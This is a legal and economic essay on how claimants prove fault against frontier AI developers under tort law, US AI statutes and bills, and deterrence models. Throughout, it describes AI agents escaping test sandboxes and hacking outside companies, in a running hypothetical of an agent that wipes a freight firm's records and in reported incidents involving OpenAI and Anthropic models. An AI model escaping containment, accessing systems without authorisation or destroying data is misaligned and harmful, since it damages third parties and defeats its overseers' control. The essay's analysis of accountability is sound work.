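# Frontier AI liability rules and the proof of fault in court

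## Fault elements and how courts decide whether they are proved

Liability law determines who pays when one party's activity harms another. In artificial intelligence, it mostly concerns frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose models. Most rules that could make such a company pay contain a fault element, which means the claimant must prove something about how the company behaved or what it knew, as well as that its model caused harm. In the United States, the default is tort law, the largely judge-made law of civil wrongs. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers today. The company being sued holds most of the evidence of such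 a failure.

Suppose a developer tests how well a new AI agent can hack. The agent is a model that plans and carries out long computer tasks by itself, and the test runs in a sandbox, a closed-off network that the agent should have no way of leaving. Without being told to, the agent uses a flaw in a piece of connecting software to reach the open internet, breaks into the servers of a freight company that has never dealt with the developer, and wipes the company's booking records. Something close to this has happened. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing got out and hacked another company.

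### The scale of fault

The level of fault the freight company has to prove, from none to deliberate harm, depends on the rule it sues under.

| Fault element | What the claimant must prove about the developer | A version of the example that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing, beyond the fact that its activity caused the harm | The developer took every sensible precaution and the agent still got out |
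| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care | Nobody checked whether the connecting software was secure |
| Recklessness | It consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk | An engineer reported the flaw as a likely way out, and her manager ran the test anyway to save a week |
| Knowledge | It was actually aware of the fact or danger | Staff watched the agent enter outside servers and let it run |
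| Intent | It meant to bring about the result | Staff set the agent on the freight company |

Strict liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause even if they were careful, already applies to some older dangers. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone's blasting. Courts reserve strict liability for activities they class as abnormally dangerous, and they are slow to add new ones (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*).

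Recklessness and knowledge both depend on the actual state of mind of someone at the company. Constructive knowledge is a weaker substitute, which a claimant proves by showing that the developer should have been aware. Criminal law also distinguishes acting "knowingly" from the more demanding standard of acting "willfully". According to Just Security, an online law journal, a defendant acts "knowingly" if he is aware of the facts that make his conduct criminal, even if he does not know it is unlawful; to act "willfully", he must also know that he is breaking the law.

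One event can support different pleadings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several advocacy groups filed in November, alleges that OpenAI did not discover the July break-in until days after it happened. Another nonprofit's suit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok. If the company did not know, the natural charge is negligence for poor monitoring. If it knew, the charge becomes recklessness or something more serious, which is harder to prove.

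A statute can also require more than one fault element. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, has a clause that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a law-firm alert about the July incidents, see a plausible case of recklessness where a company switches off a model's safeguards and leaves it a route to outside networks. That seems right about the damage, but the clause also requires intentional access, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks in. They cite an older precedent, *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a conviction over a self-replicating program that spread across university and military computers without further direction. But Morris released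 his program onto the network himself, whereas the developer in the example meant to keep its agent contained. The developer might therefore avoid liability under this clause because it didn't intend the access, even if it was reckless about everything else.

### What a negligence claimant must show

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) applies these four elements to AI.

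Duty of care is usually easy to establish. A company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of personal injury or property damage, including strangers such as the freight company. But courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, such as lost profits that don't result from physical damage, although Choi notes that they have been more generous in data-breach cases. The freight company's claim goes ahead if the court treats the wiped records as damaged property, but if the court sees only a week of lost bookings, it may dismiss the case without considering how careful the developer was.

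Breach is the element that establishes fault. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide "how a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. The test is objective, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know about a commonly used technique. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) emphasises that US courts look to reasonable practice and not merely common practice, so a developer also cannot rely only on having done what others in its industry do. But developers do not have to adopt research so new that the field has not settled on it. There is a lot of room for argument between those limits, because there are few frontier developers and their methods change fast.

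Negligence requires an actual injury. If the agent had gone through the freight company's servers without causing any harm, the developer might have been grossly careless without having committed negligence.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and that it was not too remote or unforeseeable. A developer could argue that it never imagined such an escape, but that defence is getting weaker as each real incident makes the next easier to foresee. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described almost this case as a hypothetical, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. Blaming the model's unpredictability is also a poor defence, since releasing a volatile system without proper controls is itself careless. A recent California law, AB 316, also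 bars defendants from arguing that the AI was to blame.

### The model's act and the developer's lapse

The freight company may be able to prove from its own server records that the agent wiped the database, which would show that the model caused the harm. Negligence also requires proof that the developer's lapse caused it. Ramakrishnan uses the scholars' term "tortious-aspect causation" for this requirement that the claimant connect the injury to what specifically made the defendant's conduct unreasonable.

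How hard it is to prove causation depends on the lapse. If the developer skipped a second round of containment tests, the claimant has to show that the tests would have found the flaw, that the developer would have repaired it or called off the run, and that the repair would have held. Each step requires a guess about what would have happened, and the developer will argue that more testing would have changed nothing. If the lapse was leaving the agent connected to the internet at all, causation takes only one step, because the agent could not have escaped without the connection. A claimant with a choice of lapses should plead the one most directly connected to the harm, even if a less direct one looks worse.

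Weil has argued that the opacity of AI models makes the link between a developer's carelessness and the harm so hard to prove that developers should face strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have met such difficulties before and loosened the rules. Where a manufacturer gave no warning, many courts presume that the user would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Juries also tend to decide breach and causation together in a single verdict, so strong proof of carelessness can make up for weak proof of causation. This is a convincing account of what courts do, but it is less useful to a claimant deciding whether to sue, who cannot know in advance that a judge will be lenient.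 It also makes evidence of carelessness more important, because that evidence helps to prove both breach and causation.

### Burdens and standards of proof

The claimant normally carries two burdens. The burden of production requires the claimant to bring enough evidence on each element for a reasonable jury to find in the claimant's favour. The judge decides whether the claimant has met this burden and, if not, can end the case before a jury hears it. The burden of persuasion requires convincing the factfinder, which is the jury or, in a trial without one, the judge. If the factfinder finds the evidence evenly balanced, the party with this burden loses.

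Ramakrishnan expects that when a model behaves egregiously, its victim will usually find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. He cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a suit over a chatbot. The case is weak support for his claim because a motion to dismiss tests what the claimant alleges, not what she can prove. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence.

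How convinced the factfinder must be depends on the kind of case. In an ordinary civil suit, the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, or above 50 percent. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard, requiring that the claim be highly probable. California and many other states apply it to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant and which typically require recklessness or worse. In criminal cases, prosecutors must prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt. Courts attach no official percentages to these two higher standards.

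States of mind that are harder to prove therefore tend to require higher standards of proof. Suppose discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and testimony, turns up one message from an engineer saying "that proxy worries me". Alongside other evidence, it might help persuade a jury to find negligence. It would be unlikely to prove to a high probability that the engineer's managers consciously ignored a serious risk, and no prosecutor would want to rest a conviction on it. The anti-hacking statute is a partial exception because it lets injured parties bring civil suits over the same offences, with the same wording on intent, under the preponderance standard.

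### Who can bring the case

The freight company is the obvious claimant. Its customers might sue if the agent exposed their data, and its shareholders might sue if the share price fell. But victims do not always want to sue. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive said he had no plans to sue, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

A state attorney general can sue without waiting for the victim to do so. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law, seeking an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the roughly 700 agents in the July incident, the penalty would be $1.75 million. That is very little for a company of OpenAI's size, so the injunction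 is the larger threat. Advocacy groups have used the same statute, but private plaintiffs, unlike public officials, must show that they themselves lost money or property.

US regulators have pursued companies for misdescribing their security before a breach. The central question in those cases is whether a statement was misleading. Prosecutors have the strongest investigative powers but also the heaviest burden of proof. An executive order of June 2026 directs the US Attorney General to prioritize computer-crime cases against people who use AI to break into systems.

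### Where the facts are

Courts can decide whether an AI developer was careful without understanding how its neural network works internally. In suits against carmakers, they look at company policies, deliberate release decisions and accident rates, and Ramakrishnan sees no reason to treat AI differently. The relevant facts come from a few sources within the developer.

Training teams choose the data, decide which behaviour to reward, and fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples) to refuse dangerous requests. Evaluation teams test what the model can do and how it tends to behave, and in the running example they also built the sandbox. Senior staff then decide whether to offer the model through the company's own servers, release it first to trusted users, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up the model), which nobody can recall once they are published. A company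 that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor for misuse, change the model's behaviour and cut users off, and the monitoring leaves records. Some of the riskiest use happens before any release, when a developer uses its newest model for its own research.

In the suit that the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, brought against OpenAI, the dispute about fault centers on how the company evaluated and released its chatbot. The family alleges that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of safety researchers. OpenAI says that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed. Internal records could support both claims or neither.

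### What makes an element provable

A claimant may be unable to prove a fault element even when the law defines it clearly. A claimant can prove one only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. Someone created the evidence. If the developer never tested the sandbox, there is no test result. Liability itself can discourage testing, because a record of a risk helps to prove both causation and awareness. Cohen and colleagues give companies the opposite advice: to record the risk assessment, the containment measures and who approved them, since a documented analysis can defeat a charge of recklessness. The same record would help the claimant if the analysis was poor.

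2. The developer kept it. After OpenAI's disclosure Anthropic went back through transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations. Two of the three had noticed nothing. Had the company deleted the transcripts, those two might never have learned that they had a claim.

3. The claimant can obtain it. Discovery is a powerful tool, but it generally opens only after the claimant has filed a suit, and a judge may dismiss a thin complaint before it yields anything. Even then a developer can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers.

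4. The court will admit it. A document needs someone to authenticate it, and expert evidence has to rest on reliable methods. Some telling facts are off limits for policy reasons. If the developer repaired its sandbox the day after the escape, US federal courts will not let the claimant use the repair to prove negligence, though it may come in for other purposes, such as showing that a repair was feasible if the developer denies it.

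5. The factfinder can understand it. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about self-driving cars, feared that trials would sink into "esoteric, alleged engineering failures". An ignored warning is easy to follow. A dispute over whether a different training method would have made the agent less inclined to escape is much harder, and jurors who already know that it escaped may overrate how obvious the danger was.

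6. Getting it costs less than the case is worth. Suppose the freight company lost $600,000 and has an even chance of winning. Its claim is worth about $300,000. If experts and document review would cost $400,000, and each side pays its own way, as is usual in the United States, it should not sue, even though it may well be in the right. The developer can do the same sum, and most viable claims end in a settlement whose size reflects it.

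## What AI statutes and bills require a claimant to prove

Ordinary negligence law applies unless legislators replace it. A statute can change the fault a claimant must prove, limit who may sue or shift the burden of proof, and since 2024 American lawmakers have tried all three with AI developers. The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law. Eastland reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue it would work better than new rules. She also reports that few precedents establish how careful an AI company must be.

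In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo predicts that courts that see AI as socially useful will not impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes a strict liability bill, calls this "an impossible burden" because information about the relevant choices is held inside a few companies. This is an overstatement, since discovery is meant to give plaintiffs access to such information. But how much internal company evidence a claimant needs depends heavily on the wording of the rule.

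### Reasonable care

California's SB 1047 is the best-known attempt to write a duty of care for frontier developers. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. It would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to keep those models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harms, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, which the sponsors softened to "reasonable care" shortly before the final vote.

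The attorney general would have brought the case and carried the burden of proof. The bill listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented and managed the risks

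None of these was conclusive, but a court could tell from the list what evidence to look for. The comparison would also be easier now than in 2024, because California has since required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks.

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, applied the same standard to algorithmic discrimination. It required developers of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Only the attorney general could sue. A developer that had met the act's documentation and disclosure duties gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care. To overcome that presumption, the state would have needed evidence of the developer's conduct beyond its paperwork. Lawmakers later postponed the act's start from February to June 2026.

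Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a federal duty of care in September 2026 and had published no text. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. If the final wording also refers to a goal, a company might argue that it satisfied the duty by aiming at safety, however poor its methods, and the claimant would have to disprove its good intentions. A duty to take reasonable care in design avoids that argument because the test is objective.

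The draft would also override state AI laws and, depending on how the negotiators word that clause, could block ordinary negligence suits in state courts. That wording could matter more to an injured company than the new duty, which would not help the company if only the government could enforce it.

### Recklessness and intent

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) creates no new claim and would make developers harder to sue. It provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and met some publication requirements. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention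 in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

The thresholds can protect a developer from liability for a very large loss but not for a smaller one caused by the same carelessness. Suppose the developer in the running example releases its agent after careless testing, and the agent wipes one freight company's records, causing a loss of $600,000. The shield does not apply, and the company can sue for negligence. If the agent does the same to the whole industry and causes $2 billion in damage, the shield can protect the developer from paying anything. When losses are close to the $1 billion threshold, victims would have reason to argue that they lost less and the developer that they lost more.

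SB 3444 does not assign the burden of proving recklessness or its absence. There are two plausible readings.

On the reading that favours victims, the shield is a defence, and the developer must prove that it qualifies. Courts usually expect a party that relies on an exemption to prove that it applies. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the US Supreme Court required an employer to prove an exemption from age-discrimination law. The Illinois Supreme Court similarly held in *Van Meter v. Darien Park District* (2003) that local governments must prove the statutory immunities they claim.

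The developer would answer that the bill replaces negligence with recklessness for critical harms, so the claimant must prove recklessness. It could point to laws that protect volunteers and rescuers from suits unless they behave wilfully. Under those laws, injured people generally have to plead and prove the wilful conduct. The phrase "did not recklessly cause" can describe either a defence or the absence of an element, so the negative wording doesn't settle whether the claimant must prove recklessness.

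The first reading seems stronger, mainly because the bill puts the fault condition in the same sentence as the publication conditions, which a developer would be expected to prove. A drafter could remove the doubt with a few words. The burden of proof matters because a developer that has to prove it was not reckless has a reason to keep its risk assessments, while one that can wait for the claimant to prove recklessness may be better off without them. If the shield fails, the claimant still has to win an ordinary tort case.

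The publication conditions are easier to check. The developer must have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at the time of release. These conditions do not apply if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. That exception adds a dispute over what the developer should have foreseen, and again neither side is assigned the burden of proof. A developer can also satisfy the requirements by agreeing to be bound by certain European Union safety requirements or by making a qualifying agreement with a US federal agency. Neither agreement would show whether the developer was reckless about a particular model.

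OpenAI backed SB 3444 and Anthropic opposed it, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI said it backed the bill because the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic supported SB 3261, which would require public safety and child-protection plans and make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

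Law professor Anat Lior told Munis that SB 3444 sets the bar "very low" for developers, because the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores state of mind and because intent involving AI is very hard to prove. Her second point holds, at least for intent, whichever side bears the burden of proof. Her first applies only if courts class frontier AI with explosives and other abnormally dangerous activities, which they have not decided. Even so, the bill clearly requires less of developers than ordinary negligence law does.

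SB 3444 was in a Senate committee in late March 2026, when the committee's deadline moved to 24 April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). In June the legislature passed a different frontier AI bill, SB 315, which imposes transparency and audit duties.

Texas has an intent-based law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" suicide, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and only after giving the company 60 days to fix the violation. Each violation that a company cannot fix carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

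The attorney general can demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance measures and safeguards before filing suit, but must still prove what the developer was trying to do. The rushed release that the Raine family alleges would, if proved, be strong evidence of negligence. It would prove little under TRAIGA, because a company that ignores warnings about suicide in its hurry to release a product is not aiming to encourage suicide. The freight company's case fits the statute even less well, since nobody designed the agent to commit a crime.

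Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use in AI cases because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a bill to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking can apply to both. Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since introduced legislation that would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents.

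Press accounts of the fault element differ. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that makes developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. In practice that is a negligence standard, so the freight company could succeed by showing that ordinary safeguards would have contained the agent. Under a recklessness standard, it would also need something like proof that the developer ignored a warning.

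### Published promises

California, New York and Illinois have taken another approach, in which the main question is whether a developer did what it promised. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same template and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote just after the Illinois legislature sent its bill to the governor. SB 315's framework duties begin a year after it takes effect. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

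The state attorney general can win a case without showing that anyone was hurt. Suppose a company's framework commits it to testing every new model for dangerous hacking skills before using it internally. If the attorney general obtains records showing that a model went into use on 3 March and its test report is dated 20 March, the case is strong. A jury can follow it without learning how the model works, and does not have to decide whether earlier testing would have prevented an attack. The attorney general therefore avoids most of the causation problems that a negligence claimant faces.

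A vaguer promise would be harder to enforce. If the company had promised "appropriate testing at suitable intervals", both sides would need experts to argue over what was appropriate, and the case would look much like an ordinary negligence trial. The laws require a framework to cover certain topics, including risk thresholds and responses to incidents, but largely let the developer decide how firmly to commit itself. A company that promises more than its rivals takes on more legal risk, so a cautious lawyer would prefer modest promises.

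The laws also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. SB 53 brings fault back in here by exempting statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that it has completed all its required tests, but an engineer has miscounted and one is missing. The statement is false, but a misled executive might still escape liability if relying on the engineer was reasonable. The statement would be much harder to defend if the executive had received a message about the missing test. The charge that the company failed to run the test doesn't depend on what the executive believed, so the attorney general would do well to bring both charges.

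California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties are small: $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. Private parties cannot sue for breaches of the safety duties in any of the three states, although California lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation. The freight company would therefore need a separate claim to recover its losses.

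These laws could still generate evidence for a claimant. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and developers there must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years, and a claimant could request those in discovery.

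### Product defects and harm to third parties

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal claim modelled on product liability, the law that makes manufacturers answer for dangerous goods. Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025 as S. 2937, as noted in Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* (2025). It expressly puts the burden on the claimant, who must prove the case "by a preponderance of the evidence". The claimant has a choice of four routes:

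1. The developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the product.
2. It failed to take reasonable care in providing instructions or warnings.
3. The product did not conform to an express warranty, meaning a definite promise or factual statement about it.
4. The product was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable way.

Under each route, the claimant must also prove that the lapse or defect was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause that the law treats as closely enough connected to the harm.

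For a design claim, the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risk, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". For a language model, the alternative might be different training data or more training to refuse dangerous requests. Proving that the alternative would have worked can be difficult, because an expert may need access to the model and perhaps enough computing power to train another version. However, the bill defines design broadly to include training, testing and unexpected behaviours that appear in the product, so a developer could not easily argue that hacking ability was outside the design merely because nobody planned it.

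For a missing warning, the claimant must prove that the developer knew of the risk or reasonably should have foreseen it given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Published research could be enough to prove that the developer should have foreseen the risk, which is called constructive knowledge. However, a warning to customers would not have helped the freight company, because it never used the product.

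The fourth route imposes strict liability, so the developer is liable for a defect even if it "exercised all possible care". The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, and the bill does not define a defect separately for this route. For the claims based on reasonable care, the bill lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, and it treats a product as defective if it violated a safety statute. A court might apply these rules to strict liability too, or might hold that Congress left them out on purpose.

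The bill counts financial injury as harm, so the freight company would not need to persuade a court that wiped records are damaged property. But under strict liability it would have to show that the product was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and the agent escaped during an internal test. It is also unclear whether a company can sue. The bill defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, but its enforcement section gives the right to sue to the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. The headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", which suggests that the sponsors meant to include companies, and they should say so in the enforcement section.

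If the company can sue, the bill could also make its case worth bringing. The case would cost $400,000 for an even chance of winning $600,000, but the bill allows a successful claimant to recover reasonable lawyers' fees and litigation costs. If the company could recover all $400,000, a win would bring in $1 million, and the expected recovery would be $500,000, which is more than the case would cost.

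The Act's sponsors chose not to prescribe particular development steps, according to a one-page summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. That leaves room for new safety methods, but a court would have to judge reasonable care without a list like the one in SB 1047. The Act would apply to any suit filed after enactment, regardless of when the harm occurred, according to the committee's section-by-section guide. It would leave stronger state protections in place.

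Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced another U.S. Senate bill, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would give a developer immunity from civil suits over errors that occur when doctors, lawyers and other learned professionals use its product, if the developer publishes technical information about its model. Claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use would survive. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty AI diagnosis might therefore have to show that the developer knew it was misdescribing the product. The faulty diagnosis would not prove such knowledge, and neither would a test showing that the model often makes the same mistake, unless the developer had seen the result.

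Representative Lori Trahan's draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, named in full in a news release that Targeted News Service carried on 7 October 2026, would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue. For the freight company, the dispute would shift away from the engineer's message about the proxy and towards whether the developer's agent wiped the database. The company would still have to prove causation and the size of its loss.

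The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, also covers harm to outsiders. The sponsors released the text on 2 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as holding developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That description does not mention carelessness by the developer. If the operative clause is equally broad, it would solve the intent problem under the anti-hacking statute, because the developer could not defend itself by showing that it never wanted the break-in. If the clause also requires a failure of reasonable care, the freight company would again have to prove what happened inside the developer's company.

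The sponsors' November summary, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), emphasised government enforcement. The sponsors promise civil penalties and a federal minimum that states may exceed. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators' findings could become useful evidence because the developer would not control them. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

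None of these federal proposals is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### How much depends on the developer's own records

The rules in the table are in rough order, from those where a claimant could prove a case mostly with outside evidence to those where proof depends most on facts inside the company.

| Text | Who sues | What must be proved | Where the main evidence is | Status in December 2026 |
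|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act | Injured third parties | The developer's agent caused harm; carelessness is not required | Victim's records, plus developer's logs if the agent's origin is disputed | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act, third-party liability | Injured third parties, as reported | An unintended action by the model harmed them | Much the same | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
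| AI LEAD Act, warranty and defect routes | US and state attorneys general; individuals | A broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | Public statements and tests of the model | Introduced September 2025 |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | State attorney general | The developer broke its framework or made a materially false statement | Published framework, compared with internal records | SB 53 in force; RAISE starts January 2027; SB 315 passed in June 2026, to start January 2027 |
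| AI LEAD Act, design and warning routes | US and state attorneys general; individuals | Failure to take reasonable care | Internal decisions, compared with industry practice and research | Introduced September 2025 |
| SB 1047 | California's attorney general | Failure to take reasonable care | Safety protocol, internal records and rivals' protocols | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Colorado's AI Act, 2024 text | Colorado's attorney general | Failure to take reasonable care, despite any presumption | Compliance documents and internal records | Enacted 2024; start postponed to June 2026 |
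| RISE Act, surviving fraud claims | Injured persons | Fraud or knowing misrepresentation | Internal messages and test results | Introduced June 2025 |
| SB 3444 | Anyone with an existing claim | Recklessness or intent, or their absence; burden unassigned | Risk assessments and messages to decision-makers | In committee in March 2026 |
| TRAIGA, ban on inciting harm | Texas's attorney general | The developer intentionally aimed at the forbidden result | Evidence of the developer's purpose | In force since January 2026 |

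The Hawley–Murphy bill would require about as much proof as the reasonable care rules if its test is "reasonable limits", but much more if its test is recklessness. What a claimant must prove under the Senate duty-of-care draft is also unsettled, because it is still undecided who can enforce it and whether a company's safety goals are enough.

The lack of outside evidence is a less serious problem for an attorney general who can demand documents before filing, because that power allows investigation of violations that a private claimant would have too little evidence to sue over. The California, New York and Illinois laws are therefore easier to enforce than their reliance on internal records suggests. TRAIGA gives the state a similar advantage, but the state still cannot obtain evidence of a purpose that the developer never had.

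Even under strict liability, a victim who cannot tell whose agent caused the damage may need the developer's records. The freight company's server logs might show that an intruder came through a rented cloud machine, but nothing linking it to a particular AI company. Strict liability does little to help that victim, or one that never noticed the break-in, unless the developer has to keep its logs and tell the victim what happened.

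## Economic models of liability when fault is hard to prove

A developer decides how much to spend on safety before anyone knows whether a claimant could prove that the developer was careless. Economists have modelled this kind of decision since the 1960s, beginning with crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Whether the law deters them depends on how severe the punishment is and how likely they are to receive it.

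Risk-neutral people care only about the average outcome of a gamble, so how much a fine deters them depends only on its size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine deters them as much as a certain fine of $100,000. Becker concluded that the cheapest way to deter such people is to catch very few of them and fine them heavily, because police and courts cost money while a fine only moves money from one person to another.

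Applied to liability, this suggests that difficulty proving fault does little to weaken deterrence as long as courts award more. If the freight company could prove fault only one time in four, its $600,000 loss would deter the developer no more than a guaranteed bill for $150,000. A court could make up the difference by awarding four times the loss, or $2.4 million. Dividing damages by the probability of liability became standard advice in law and economics. The advice can fail when the chance of liability depends on how careful the developer was, and it fails when the developer cannot pay.

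### Strict liability and negligence with perfect proof

Beyond some point, another precaution costs more than the harm it prevents. Economists call care efficient when it minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) writes this total as x + p(x)l, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and l is the loss.

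Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm it causes, so its total costs match society's and it chooses the efficient level of care. Negligence can lead to the same choice if courts set reasonable care at the efficient level and detect every lapse. The developer then pays for all the harm if it falls short of the standard and for none if it meets it.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much risky activity they allow. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway, so it may release too many dangerous models. This argument goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), and Weil uses a version of it to support strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which a Pennsylvania court held that a drug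 company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He is probably right about the law, but this kind of carelessness is harder to prove than a missed test because the jury has to weigh all the model's benefits against all its risks.

### When the standard is uncertain

Developers rarely know in advance what a court will call reasonable. That uncertainty can produce too little care or too much, as Craswell and Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, had set out the mathematics a year earlier. They let x stand for how careless the defendant is, B(x) for what it gains by being that careless, L(x) for the expected harm to others, and F(x) for the chance that a court holds it liable. The defendant then expects to gain

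B(x) − F(x)L(x).

At x*, the level of carelessness that is best for society, the slope of this expression is

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*),

where the primes stand for rates of change. If the slope is positive, the defendant gains by being more careless than it should be. If it is negative, the defendant gains by being more careful. The first term is the extra harm that the defendant expects to get away with. The second comes from the fact that a little more care reduces its chance of having to pay any damages at all.

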